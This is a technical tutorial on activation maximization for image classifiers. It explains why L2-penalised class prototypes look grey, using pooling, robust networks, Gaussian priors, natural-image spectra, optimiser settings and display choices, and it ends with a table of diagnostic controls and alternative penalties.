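Max-pooling also affects where marks appear. Let x_1 and x_2 now be the strengths of the same feature at two places in the image, and fix the norm at 1. If the score is max(x_1, x_2), a single copy is best, either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and scores 1. Two equal copies each have strength 0.71, so they score only 0.71. If the score is x_1 + x_2, two equal copies are best, scoring 1.41 compared with 1 for a single copy.

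An L2 penalty gives the same arrangements. The maximum produces one mark of strength 1/(2λ), and the sum two marks of that strength.

Many classifiers combine the two operations, taking a maximum within each small window and adding up the results from different windows. A simple version is

S = max(x_1, x_2) + max(x_3, x_4)

The best image for this score has one mark in each pair. This may explain why the early prototypes are described both as a few marks in particular places and as object parts scattered over the whole image. Within a window, a single strong mark scores highest, but the same feature can appear again in the next window.

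The network's final layers also affect the prototype. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all 49 positions before computing the class scores, so a feature counts equally at every position, and many weaker copies can score higher than one strong copy. AlexNet and VGG16 end in fully connected layers with separate weights for each position, so they can favour some positions over others.

The exact position of a mark is often weak evidence about the class. The derivative of max(x_1, x_2) is nonzero only with respect to the larger value, so a tiny difference in the initial noise can decide which of two neighbouring places gets the mark. Repeating the search from several random starts shows which positions are stable.

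The L2 penalty does not favour images with few marks. It depends only on the image's norm, so the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same penalty. Because the penalty squares each pixel value, spreading a fixed total of added brightness over more pixels lowers it. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would be the same however the brightness is spread, and it can hold weakly useful pixels at exactly zero, which the L2 penalty cannot.

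### Robust networks as a test

If the edges come from the network, changing the network while keeping a similar L2 limit should change the picture. Adversarially robust networks allow this test. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and adjusts the weights so the network still classifies the altered image correctly.

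The two-pixel example suggests that training against adversarial attacks should remove the edge from a prototype. With weights (1, −1), the score is always exactly 1 or −1, but a change of norm 0.8 can shift it by 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13, which is enough to reverse every prediction. With weights (1, 0), the same change shifts the score by only 0.8. If d is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, this second classifier is right 98% of the time without an attack and 66% of the time under one, compared with 100% and 0% for the first. Training against such attacks therefore favours (1, 0), although it is slightly less accurate when there is no attack.

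*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports a corresponding difference in gradients calculated at photographs. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed relevant features of the photograph, such as its edges. So an adversarially trained network's gradient can still contain many edges, but they tend to be ones a person would also see in the photograph.

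The closest test of prototypes comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They started from photographs and used gradient ascent to raise the score of a different class, keeping the L2 norm of the total change within 40 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For a 224 × 224 image, that allows a typical change of about 26 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value. This limit works much like an L2 penalty centred on the starting photograph. If the search reaches the limit, the change at the optimum is again a scaled copy of the input gradient.

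In one comparison, an ordinary network gave a grainy version of the original photograph, while two robust networks gave images that visibly resembled the new class. One of the robust networks was adversarially trained. The other used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many copies of the image with random noise added.

Kaur and colleagues also varied the smoothing noise, using standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The search tended to produce a single coherent object at the highest level and to scatter features of the class over the image at the lowest. Repeated fragments therefore depend on more than the pooling layers. The effect of the noise also fits the two-pixel formula, where adding more separate noise to each pixel makes the negative weight smaller. Even so, some of the pictures they generated from random starting images were not coherent overall, and one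 solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same L2 limit of 40 to generate images from scratch. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against changes with a norm of up to 3, about 2 brightness levels per colour value. They then adjusted each image over 60 gradient steps to make the network classify it as a chosen class, with no other regulariser. The results looked realistic enough to compare with those of dedicated image generators. They scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which uses another classifier to rate how recognisable and varied a set of images is, better than the 233.1 of the generator BigGAN. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better).

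Santurkar and her co-authors suggest that their high Inception Score may partly reflect the method, because images optimised to get a confident prediction from one classifier often get one from another. Their starting images also matter. They drew each one from a Gaussian distribution fitted to training photographs of the chosen class, so it already contained the typical colours and coarse layout of that class, whereas a search from the mean image would start without them.

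Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, avoided this problem by starting from noise, from unrelated photographs and, in one experiment, from a plain grey image. They maximised single units in the layer just before the class scores, without any regulariser. Each unit in a robust ResNet-50 produced recognisable features that stayed much the same across starting images, whereas the images from an ordinary ResNet-50 often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Even when the search included random shifts and rotations to suppress noise, ordinary networks did clearly worse than robust ones.

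Both of Engstrom's networks were ResNet-50s with the same filter sizes, strides and pooling, so architecture alone cannot explain why ordinary networks give unrecognisable images. Much of the effect must come from the weights learned in training. But none of these three experiments maximised a class score from the mean image under an L2 penalty, so they do not show exactly what the grey pictures of 2013 would have looked like with a robust network.

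Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a general explanation. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. If a network's output changes less when an image moves out of that part than when it moves within it, the gradient must point mostly in directions that lead to other natural images. They show this mathematically and confirm it for networks made robust in three ways, including adversarial training and smoothing. They also identify a regime of excessive robustness, which affects both accuracy and how natural the gradients look.

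Researchers still use robust networks for this purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks because their gradients follow natural variations between images, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide image generation. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that most of the evidence that these gradients match human vision comes from pictures that look right to researchers rather than from experiments with human subjects.

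*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* also cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function h(x) to every class score. The factor exp(h) cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every score changes by ∇h. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore have different L2 prototypes. Maximising the log of the class probability instead of the score avoids this particular problem.

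A prototype from a robust network is evidence about that network, not an ordinary one trained on the same photographs. The robust ResNet-50 that Herdt and colleagues tested correctly classified 57.89% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 76.15% for the ordinary version. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more.

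Some of the lost accuracy may have come from real information. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the class, and nonrobust if a tiny change to the image can make it correlate with a different class instead. An ordinary classifier can classify images correctly using such features. Its prototype may look like meaningless texture to a person and still accurately show what raises the score.

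## What the penalty assumes about images

A classifier gives the probability of a class for any image, but not how likely the image itself is. The L2 penalty adds an assumption about that. Subtracting λ||x||² from the log-probability of a class is the same as assuming, before knowing the class, that every pixel value is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on the mean colour. Real photographs are very different, and the differences account for much of what the prototypes lack.

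### From penalty to prior

Bayes' rule connects the classifier to an assumption about images:

p(x | c) = P_c(x) · p(x) / P(c)

On the left is the probability density of the image x among images of class c. P_c(x) is the classifier's softmax probability. The prior, p(x), is the density of x among all images, whatever their class. P(c) is the overall frequency of the class, which is the same for every x and so doesn't affect the search. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

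log p(x | c) = log P_c(x) + log p(x) + constant

Montavon and colleagues use this identity to replace the L2 penalty with the logarithm of a better prior. It also shows which prior the penalty already stands for. Suppose that each of the d entries of x is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The density of the whole image is the product of d bell curves, and its logarithm is

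log p(x) = −||x||² / (2σ²) − (d/2) · log(2πσ²)

The last term is constant, and the first is −λ||x||² with λ = 1/(2σ²). So the image that maximizes log P_c(x) − λ||x||² is the most probable image of class c under this Gaussian prior, and the choice of λ sets σ = 1/√(2λ). With entries in brightness levels, λ = 0.01 gives a σ of about 7 levels and λ = 0.0001 gives about 71.

Nguyen and colleagues give the same interpretation and point out that it requires the log-probability, not the raw class score. Maximizing the score of "hartebeest", for example, is likely to raise the score of "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The objective of Simonyan and his co-authors, which uses the raw score, corresponds to a different prior. Since S_c equals log P_c plus the logarithm of Σ_k exp(S_k), that prior is

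p(x) ∝ exp(−λ||x||²) · Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

The second factor gives more weight to images that raise the score of any class, so with the raw score, the assumption about images comes partly from the network under study.

### Changes with the same penalty

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Brightening all of them by 10 levels is hardly visible, but it adds 50,176 × 10² = 5,017,600 to the sum of squares in each colour channel. Changing 502 pixels by 100 levels adds almost exactly the same amount, and that is enough to draw a line two pixels wide across the whole picture, at close to the full contrast that a grey background allows.

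The class score determines which of the two appears in a prototype. Uniform brightening usually raises that score only a little in a network whose first filters respond mostly to differences between neighbouring pixels.

The penalty also ignores the correlation between a pixel's red, green and blue values. Raising all three by 10 makes a pixel lighter, while raising red and blue by 10 and lowering green by 10 tints it magenta. Both changes add 300λ, although in photographs the three values mostly rise and fall together. A learned density model in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reflects this by giving greyscale images from ImageNet a much higher density than colour ones. The L2 prior gives a greyscale image and a colour image with the same norm equal density. This may contribute to the unnatural colours that Wei and his co-authors noticed in the early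 prototypes.

### Broad tones and fine texture

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Waves with one or two cycles make up the broad layout of light and colour, and waves with a hundred make up fine texture. A sharp edge combines many frequencies, including high ones. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squared pixel values, which the L2 penalty measures, is proportional to the total power of the waves, where a wave's power is its squared amplitude. A given amount of power therefore adds the same penalty at 1 cycle as at 100.

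The L2 prior describes white noise, a random image with equal power at every frequency, like the snow on an untuned television. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, compares such noise with small greyscale photographs from the STL10 dataset. The mean and spread of brightness are nearly the same at every position in the photographs, so the L2 prior is roughly accurate for single pixels. But white noise with this mean and spread looks nothing like the photographs, because it lacks the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

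*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) uses two settings that show roughly how strong this similarity is. It takes 80 as the typical norm of a pixel's three colour values after subtracting the mean, and 80/6.5, or about 12, as the typical norm of the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. If the pixels were independent but had the same spread, the second figure would be about 160, which is 13 times larger.

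The standard description of how power depends on frequency comes from Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*. Field photographed six scenes without buildings or roads in England and Greece, and found that amplitude fell with frequency f roughly as 1/f, and power as 1/f². A wave with 32 cycles thus has about 1/32 the amplitude and 1/1024 the power of a wave with one cycle. Field attributes this to the contrast in natural scenes being much the same at every scale, so the statistics don't depend on the viewer's distance.

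Under this rule, every octave (the range from one frequency to twice that frequency) has about the same total power, because higher octaves contain more waves but each wave is weaker. In a 224-pixel image, the finest octave runs from 56 to 112 cycles. Counting from one cycle upwards, that octave holds about 15% of the power in a photograph that follows the rule and about 75% of the power in white noise.

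Six photographs are a small sample, and Field names exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky. Larger collections mostly follow the rule. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds an exponent close to −2 for photograph patches from the van Hateren collection, and *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) finds −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen patches of one savanna photograph. Koch, Denzler and Redies report in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* (2010) that even cartoons and comics have similar spectra.

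The exponent varies, however. In Randono's photographs, power falls more steeply, at about 1/f³. The review *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* notes that photographs of simple objects and plants don't follow the usual rule. This matters for ImageNet because many of its classes are single objects or plants. The case against the L2 prior holds as long as power clearly falls towards high frequencies, whatever the exponent.

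### A prior with the right spectrum

A Gaussian prior can take the similarity between pixels into account. Its covariance matrix C contains the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair, and the log-density becomes −½ xᵀC⁻¹x plus a constant. Setting the gradient of the new objective to zero gives

x* = C∇S(x*)

Here S is whichever classifier term the search maximizes. If C has σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this reduces to the L2 condition x* = ∇S(x*)/(2λ). For a linear classifier, using the covariance of the training images as C gives a multiple of the pattern that Haufe and his co-authors derive, so the misleading dark pixel in the two-pixel example disappears.

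Randono found that the strengths of different waves in photographs are almost uncorrelated. C therefore multiplies each wave in the gradient by the variance that photographs have at that frequency. Under a 1/f² prior, the multiplier at 32 cycles is 1/1024 of the multiplier at one cycle.

Suppose the gradient is equally strong at one cycle and at 32 cycles. The table gives the amplitude at 32 cycles as a fraction of the amplitude at one cycle, for Field's spectrum and for Randono's steeper one.

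| Image | Power falls as 1/f² | Power falls as 1/f³ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 prototype | 1 | 1 |
| Typical photograph | 1/32 | 1/181 |
| Prototype under a Gaussian prior with that spectrum | 1/1024 | 1/32,768 |

With Field's spectrum, the L2 prototype has 32 times too much fine detail compared with a photograph, and the prototype under the better prior has 32 times too little. Correcting the assumption about frequencies therefore turns an image with too little broad tone into one that is too blurred.

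The strength of real gradients varies with frequency. An L2 prototype would have the frequency balance of a photograph only if the gradient fell as 1/f. Under the 1/f² prior, the gradient would have to grow in proportion to f. Strides and pooling add high frequencies to the gradients of ordinary classifiers, so these gradients may be closer to the second case. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the image, so changing the prior can change the gradient as well as the multipliers applied to it.

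The 1/f² prior's penalty multiplies the power at each frequency by f², which is roughly the familiar smoothing penalty on squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It doesn't limit overall brightness, where f is zero, so that needs a separate term. The Sobolev filter of Baust and colleagues also weakens high frequencies by roughly 1/f², but they apply it to each gradient step rather than adding a penalty to the objective.

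### The most probable image is not a typical one

The better prior overshoots because activation maximization searches for the peak of a probability density, which can be very different from a typical draw. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. A typical sequence has about 600 heads, because only one sequence is all heads and an enormous number have about 600.

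The same happens with Gaussian images. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 entries. If each is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, which is the blank grey image. But the average squared norm of a sample is d, so samples lie about √d ≈ 388 from the origin. At least 99.8% of them have a norm between 384 and 392, by a bound in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024).

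The density at the blank image is about e^(d/2), or more than 10^32,000, times the density at a typical sample. Yet hardly any samples fall near the blank image, because the region around it has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a ball in d dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^d, and up to a distance of 388 this growth outweighs the fall in density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate the point with a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image. None of their samples looks like that image, although it has the highest density. They use the typical set, a concept from information theory. An image x belongs to it if −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of its average over all samples, which is the entropy of the distribution. For the Gaussian with standard deviation 1, this means

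½ · | d − ||x||² | ≤ ε

For the blank image, the left side is 75,264, so it is far outside the set for any reasonable margin.

An image in which every entry equals 1 has the same norm as a typical sample, 388, but it is a flat colour. As *StressDream* (2026) points out, a typical sample also has many other statistics close to their expected values, so raising a prototype's contrast until its norm is 388 doesn't make it a typical image.

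For a linear score w·x, the exponential of the objective, treated as a density, is a Gaussian centred on the L2 prototype, w/(2λ), with the same σ as the prior. A typical sample is therefore the prototype plus white noise. With λ = 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 levels, enough to hide a pixel that the prototype puts one level above grey. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sampler whose update includes random noise, and activation maximization with an L2 penalty as the same update without it. Leaving out the noise helps when reading a classifier, because the noise would carry no information about the network. But the result is then not an example of what images from the prior, or the class, usually look like.

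Non-Gaussian distributions can also have a gap between their most probable image and a typical one. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for high-density images in diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the search began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring test photographs of faces always raised their estimated density. The estimates also had a 97% correlation with how far an image could be compressed as a PNG file. So even with a prior learned from photographs, the most probable image of a class may be much simpler than a photograph of it.

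### How far photographs are from grey

With a typical pixel norm of 80 and 224² pixels, a photograph lies roughly 80 × 224 = 17,920 brightness levels from the mean image, a root-mean-square difference of 46 per entry. The L2 prior with this spread has λ = 1/(2 × 46.2²), or about 0.00023. White noise with the same spread lies at the same distance from the mean image, so a photograph can have the norm of a typical sample from the prior and still look almost nothing like one.

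This distance gives a photograph a very large penalty. The photograph's squared norm is about 21 times that of the image with 502 pixels changed by 100 levels in all three channels. With λ = 0.00023, its penalty is about 75,000 points. The log-probability of a class can never rise by nearly that much. If the class has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the blank image, the largest possible gain is log 1,000, or 6.9 points.

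The same comparison limits the contrast of the best prototype. The blank image has no penalty, so the best image must gain at least as much log-probability as its penalty takes away:

λ||x*||² ≤ 6.9

With λ = 0.00023, the root-mean-square change per entry can be at most 0.44 levels. If the whole change fell on 1% of the pixels, the limit there would be 4.4 levels. Starting from a probability of one in a million raises the overall limit to only 0.63 levels. A raw score has no fixed ceiling, but a gain of 100 points would still allow a root-mean-square change of only 1.7 levels.

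A user who wants visible marks therefore has to choose a much smaller λ than the spread of real pixels would suggest. When the objective is the log-probability, a root-mean-square change of 10 levels requires a λ of at most about 0.00000046, which corresponds to a prior spread of over 1,000 levels on a 256-level scale. The Gaussian interpretation is still exact at this setting, but nobody believes that photographs have such pixel values. In practice, λ is more a contrast setting than a belief about images.

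Stretching a prototype's pixel values for display corrects low contrast, but it cannot restore missing broad areas of tone, because it multiplies every wave by the same factor. In a photograph that follows the 1/f² rule, the waves from 1 to 8 cycles are about 0.5% of all waves up to 112 cycles, but they hold about 44% of the power. The L2 prior gives these waves the same variance as any others, so they become strong in a prototype only if the gradient is especially strong at those frequencies. The penalty is biased towards low contrast and against broad areas of tone and colour only relative to photographs, in which those areas are strong whether or not a classifier uses them.

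## Choosing the settings and finding which one made the image grey

Several settings besides the L2 penalty can leave a prototype mostly grey: the quantity the program maximises, the step size, the starting image, the number of steps and the display. Some of them do so even when λ is zero.

### Score, probability or log-probability

A program can maximise the class score, the class probability or the logarithm of that probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score because a search can raise the probability just by lowering other classes' scores. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as support for their reasoning.

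*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from scores, but suggests that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues raise the same possibility and point to the gradient of the probability:

∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k∇S_k)

The part in brackets is the gradient of log P_c. If the classifier has 1,000 classes and gives each a probability of 0.001 on the blank image, the gradient of P_c there is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of log P_c.

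A linear example shows how this can produce a blank picture. Suppose that 999 classes always score 0 and the chosen class scores s = w·x. The best images are multiples of w, so s measures their contrast. Let ||w||²/(2λ) be 100. If the search starts from a blank image and maximises the log-probability, it ends at s = 9.2, where the class has a probability of 91%. If it maximises the probability instead, it stops at s = 0.11, where the probability is 0.11% and the contrast is about 80 times lower. A much better image exists at s = 9.1, but the objective falls before it rises, so gradient ascent never reaches it. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the dip disappears and the search succeeds.

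Experiments have not settled which explanation is right. *Feature Visualization* reports that a reformulated softmax, which is usually easier to optimise, gave no better images than the plain probability. *DAM* (2024) compared scores, probabilities and log-probabilities as targets on 3D point clouds. Log-probabilities gave the best results, while scores produced more stray points and probabilities produced malformed shapes. DAM uses a diffusion model instead of an L2 penalty, so this ranking may not apply to grey prototypes.

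The score and the log-probability also give different patterns. For two linear classes with weights w_1 = (3, 1) and w_2 = (3, −1), the score prototype for class 1 is a multiple of (3, 1), while the log-probability prototype is a multiple of the difference w = w_1 − w_2 = (0, 2). The first pixel is therefore exactly grey in the log-probability prototype, although it is the strongest one in the score prototype. Jiang and colleagues use scores partly because a target after the softmax may remove features that other classes share. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the log-probability because of this effect, since they want to see what is unique to the class.

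The log-probability also makes the contrast much less sensitive to λ. In the two-class case, let m = w·x be the margin, meaning the score of class 1 minus that of class 2 (ignoring constants). The gradient of log P_1 is w/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. At the optimum this equals 2λx, and taking the product of both sides with w gives

m(1 + e^m) = ||w||²/(2λ)

The prototype's contrast is proportional to m, which is about 3.36 when the right-hand side is 100 and about 5.25 when it is 1,000. Cutting λ to a tenth therefore raises the contrast by only 56%, whereas it would raise the contrast of a linear score prototype tenfold. A probability of 99.99% requires a margin of 9.21, which means making the penalty about 920 times weaker than in the first case and gives only 2.7 times the contrast.

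The score has its own weakness, because its gradient can change without changing the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, treat each score as the log-density, up to a constant, of an image model implicit in the classifier. Maximising the score then finds the most probable image under that model, so they warn that the result may have limited use for interpreting the classifier. Using the log-probability only partly avoids this problem, because they also show that its gradient can change a lot while its value barely changes.

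The score is the right target for a picture comparable to those of 2013, but the log-probability is better for showing what separates a class from competing classes. Some classifiers have a softmax built into their last layer, and the tf-keras-vis documentation page *Visualizing Dense layer using ActivationMaximization* tells users to replace the softmax with a linear output before the run.

### Penalty strength and step size

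Many programs never compute λ||x||². Instead they shrink the image a little at each step:

x(t+1) = (1 − γ) · x(t) + η · g(t)

Here g is the gradient of the target, η is the step size and γ is the decay, the fraction of the image that the program removes per step. With the penalty in the objective, each step of gradient ascent shrinks the image by the fraction 2ηλ, so the two methods agree if

2λ = γ/η

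Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove the same equivalence for the weights of a network during training in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. If γ stays at 0.01, halving the step size η from 1 to 0.5 doubles λ from 0.005 to 0.01, which halves the contrast of a linear score prototype. If the penalty is in the objective instead, a smaller step only slows the search.

The order of the gradient step and the decay matters when the decay is strong. Yosinski and colleagues take the gradient step first and then shrink the result, so 2λ = γ/((1 − γ)η). Compared with shrinking first, this makes the effective penalty 1% stronger at γ = 0.01 and 43% stronger at γ = 0.3, which they use in one of their four recommended settings. At γ = 0.3, less than 3% of an image remains after ten steps, so the final image consists almost entirely of the last few gradients.

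The conversion also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists momentum and Adam as cases where decay and an L2 penalty are not equivalent. Momentum carries part of each step into the next. If it carries over 90%, a constant gradient has ten times the effect, while the effect of decay applied separately stays the same. The contrast is then ten times higher, so the conversion becomes 2λ = 0.1γ/η.

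Adam causes a bigger change, because it divides each pixel's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. For a linear score the gradient is constant, so the result is +1 or −1 for every pixel with a nonzero weight. With separate decay, these pixels all end where the shrinking balances the step, at η/γ or −η/γ. A pixel with a weight of 0.01 is then as far from grey as one with a weight of 3, and the grey background largely disappears. If the penalty is in the objective, Adam divides the combined gradient of the score and penalty, which is still zero at the same image, so the prototype is still g/(2λ).

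Loshchilov and Hutter recommend separate decay for training networks with Adam, where it gave more accurate classifiers. For an L2 prototype, the penalty belongs in the objective instead.

### Runs with decay, blur and clipping

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives the most detailed early comparison. It repeats the method of Simonyan et al. with minor changes, using a ready-made AlexNet and maximising the probability rather than the score. Each run started from the ImageNet mean image plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, or one brightness level.

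Without a penalty, the runs continued until the classifier gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99%, and the images were mostly unrecognisable. With γ = 0.01, the images were more recognisable and the average probability was 98.591%. These probabilities are not directly comparable, because 99.99% was a stopping threshold. In the two-class linear case, they correspond to margins of 9.21 and 4.25, so the penalised image would have a little under half the contrast of the unpenalised one. The description of these runs gives γ but no step size, so λ cannot be calculated.

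These runs also show that the probability can work as a target, even with decay and a starting point near the mean image. The failure in the example with 1,000 classes depends on the strength of the penalty, so it won't necessarily occur in every network.

In one variant, Nguyen and colleagues lowered γ to 0.001, blurred the image slightly after every step and set the 20% of pixels closest to the mean colour to zero. In another, they kept the same decay, reduced the step size and blurred somewhat more. Many classes then never reached 99%, though some of the pictures were clearer. They attribute the stronger regularisation to the smaller step size, since neither the decay nor the blur depends on step size. The formula 2λ = γ/η describes this effect.

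Setting pixels to zero makes them grey, whatever the value of λ. Yosinski and colleagues chose their four settings after looking at the results of 300 random combinations. Two of the four have no L2 decay. One sets the half of the pixels with the smallest values to zero, and the other sets the 90% that contribute least to the target to zero. So a grey background in these pictures is not evidence of an L2 penalty. The setting they judged best overall combines a decay of only 0.0001 with blurring.

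### Starting image and number of steps

The 2014 comparison can't show whether the penalty caused the grey background, because all its runs started close to the mean image, where a pixel with no gradient stays grey even if λ is zero.

A short run without a penalty can also look like a penalised one. For a linear score with weights w, N unpenalised steps of size η from the mean image give the image Nηw, which is also the converged L2 prototype for 2λ = 1/(Nη). Thirty steps of size 1 thus give the same picture as a finished run with λ = 1/60. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a maximum number of steps as its stopping rule, and with such a rule the step limit may determine the contrast more than the penalty does. For example, a decay of 0.0001 over 500 steps lowers the contrast of a linear prototype by only 2.5%.

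A random start makes the effect of the penalty easier to see if the run is long enough. The table gives the share of the initial noise that remains after 500 steps in a pixel with no gradient.

| Decay per step (γ) | Noise left after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 95% |

About 5/γ steps bring the noise below 1%, or 50,000 steps at γ = 0.0001. If the penalty is in the objective, the equivalent γ is 2ηλ.

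Jiang and colleagues ran the comparison from random images, using a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They maximised the scores of the digits 0, 4, 8 and 9. The pictures were full of noise without a penalty, but with an L2 penalty they showed light and dark patches that the researchers could relate to the digits. The starting images were not grey, so they can't explain this difference.

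Their method also adds fresh noise at every step, which makes the difference larger than in ordinary gradient ascent. In a simple version without momentum, after 500 steps a pixel with no gradient and no decay has accumulated 22 times the noise of a single step. With γ = 0.01, the noise levels off at about 7 times that of a single step.

Jiang and his co-authors then averaged many images from the same run. Averaging also turns pixels grey, because random deviations above and below zero cancel. A user should therefore compare single images before averaging them to find out what the penalty does.

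The starting image can affect how clearly a pattern stands out even when the goal is not to explain a classifier. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a search for images that maximise the predicted response of a brain region. Starting from black with a little noise separated the new content from the background more clearly than starting from a uniform grey. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of features in diffusion models, searches without a suitable starting image produced high-frequency noise at every setting tested.

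### Display

Converting between the network's input format and the picture on the screen can add or remove grey. For example, if a program swaps red and blue when it adds the mean image back, the warm grey background (124, 117, 104) becomes slightly bluish (104, 117, 124), which can reveal the mistake.

Many programs also stretch the contrast. Suppose one pixel ends 1,000 levels from zero and the others about 20. If the program scales the largest deviation to 127, the others end up only about 2.5 levels from grey and are practically invisible. Extreme pixels are common without a penalty, so an unpenalised image can look greyer than a penalised one on such a display.

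Keras' *Visualizing what convnets learn* stretches the pixel values differently. It subtracts the image's average, scales the result to a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds 0.5. Every image therefore averages about mid-grey, with a typical deviation of 38 brightness levels. If the search turned most of the image a uniform light grey, that area would appear roughly mid-grey. This rescaling also hides any effect of λ on a linear prototype.

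Images are safer to compare when they are all displayed as 128 + kx with the same k, along with a count of the pixels that fall outside the displayable range. Adding a stretched copy of each image can make faint marks visible.

### Finding the cause

A user can find which setting made the image grey by changing one at a time. The keras-vis library's documentation, *What is Activation Maximization?*, recommends a similar approach for unusable images. Because the penalties can dominate the search, it suggests setting all their weights to zero and then gradually raising the smoothness penalty.

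Testing a very strong penalty is also useful. Yosinski and colleagues found that too much L2 decay makes the search fail. Montavon and colleagues describe how, as a penalty that pulls the image towards a reference image grows, the prototype converges to the reference and loses its information about the class. For an ordinary L2 penalty, the reference is the mean image.

The controls below assume that the run has converged, meaning that the image is proportional to the gradient of the target. If the table specifies a noise start, the run should last at least 5/γ steps.

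| Control | What the outcome means |
|---|---|
| Set λ to 0 and leave the rest unchanged, including the number of steps | If the background stays grey, the start, a short run, clipping or the display can produce it without the penalty. If it fills with noise or marks, the penalty was holding these back. |
| Start from noise and keep λ | If the background turns grey, the grey is not just left over from the start. If the noise remains, the penalty is too weak for the length of the run. |
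| Start from noise and centre the penalty on another colour | If the background takes on that colour, the penalty sets it. If it stays grey, clipping or the display is the likely cause. |
| Cut λ to a tenth | A tenfold rise in contrast with the same pattern is what a linear score gives. A much smaller rise may mean that the target is a log-probability. A new pattern means that λ also affects which features appear. |
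| Use one fixed display scale | If grey areas gain detail, stretching had hidden it. If the marks fade, stretching had made them look stronger than they are. |

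## Replacing the penalty

If the L2 penalty makes a prototype grey, a user can replace it with another assumption about images. Most replacements restore some of the broad tones and whole objects that L2 prototypes lack. Each also leaves its own traces in the image, and stronger assumptions make it harder to tell which parts of the image come from the classifier.

### Pixel range and smoothness

Mahendran and Vedaldi use two penalties, one on extreme pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. For the first, they take the norm of each pixel's three colour values, ||x_p||, divide it by 80, a typical value for photographs, and average the sixth power over all pixels:

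N(x) = average over p of (||x_p|| / 80)⁶

Compared with a pixel at the typical norm, one at half that norm adds 1/64 as much to the penalty, and one at twice that norm adds 64 times as much. The penalty therefore hardly affects ordinary contrast but strongly limits extremes. A hard limit also forbids norms above 160, but with that limit alone, many pixels ended up saturated.

Penalizing the sixth power of each pixel's norm removes much of the grey. The penalty's slope grows with the fifth power of the norm, so at the optimum the norm is proportional to the fifth root of the score's derivative. A pixel with a hundredth of the largest derivative ends at 40% of the largest pixel's norm, compared with 1% under an L2 penalty. Faint responses become clearly visible, but a mark's contrast no longer directly measures how sensitive the score is to it.

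The second penalty is total variation. For every pixel and colour, the program takes the differences d_1 and d_2 to the next pixel on the right and the next one below, and adds up

(d_1² + d_2²)^(β/2)

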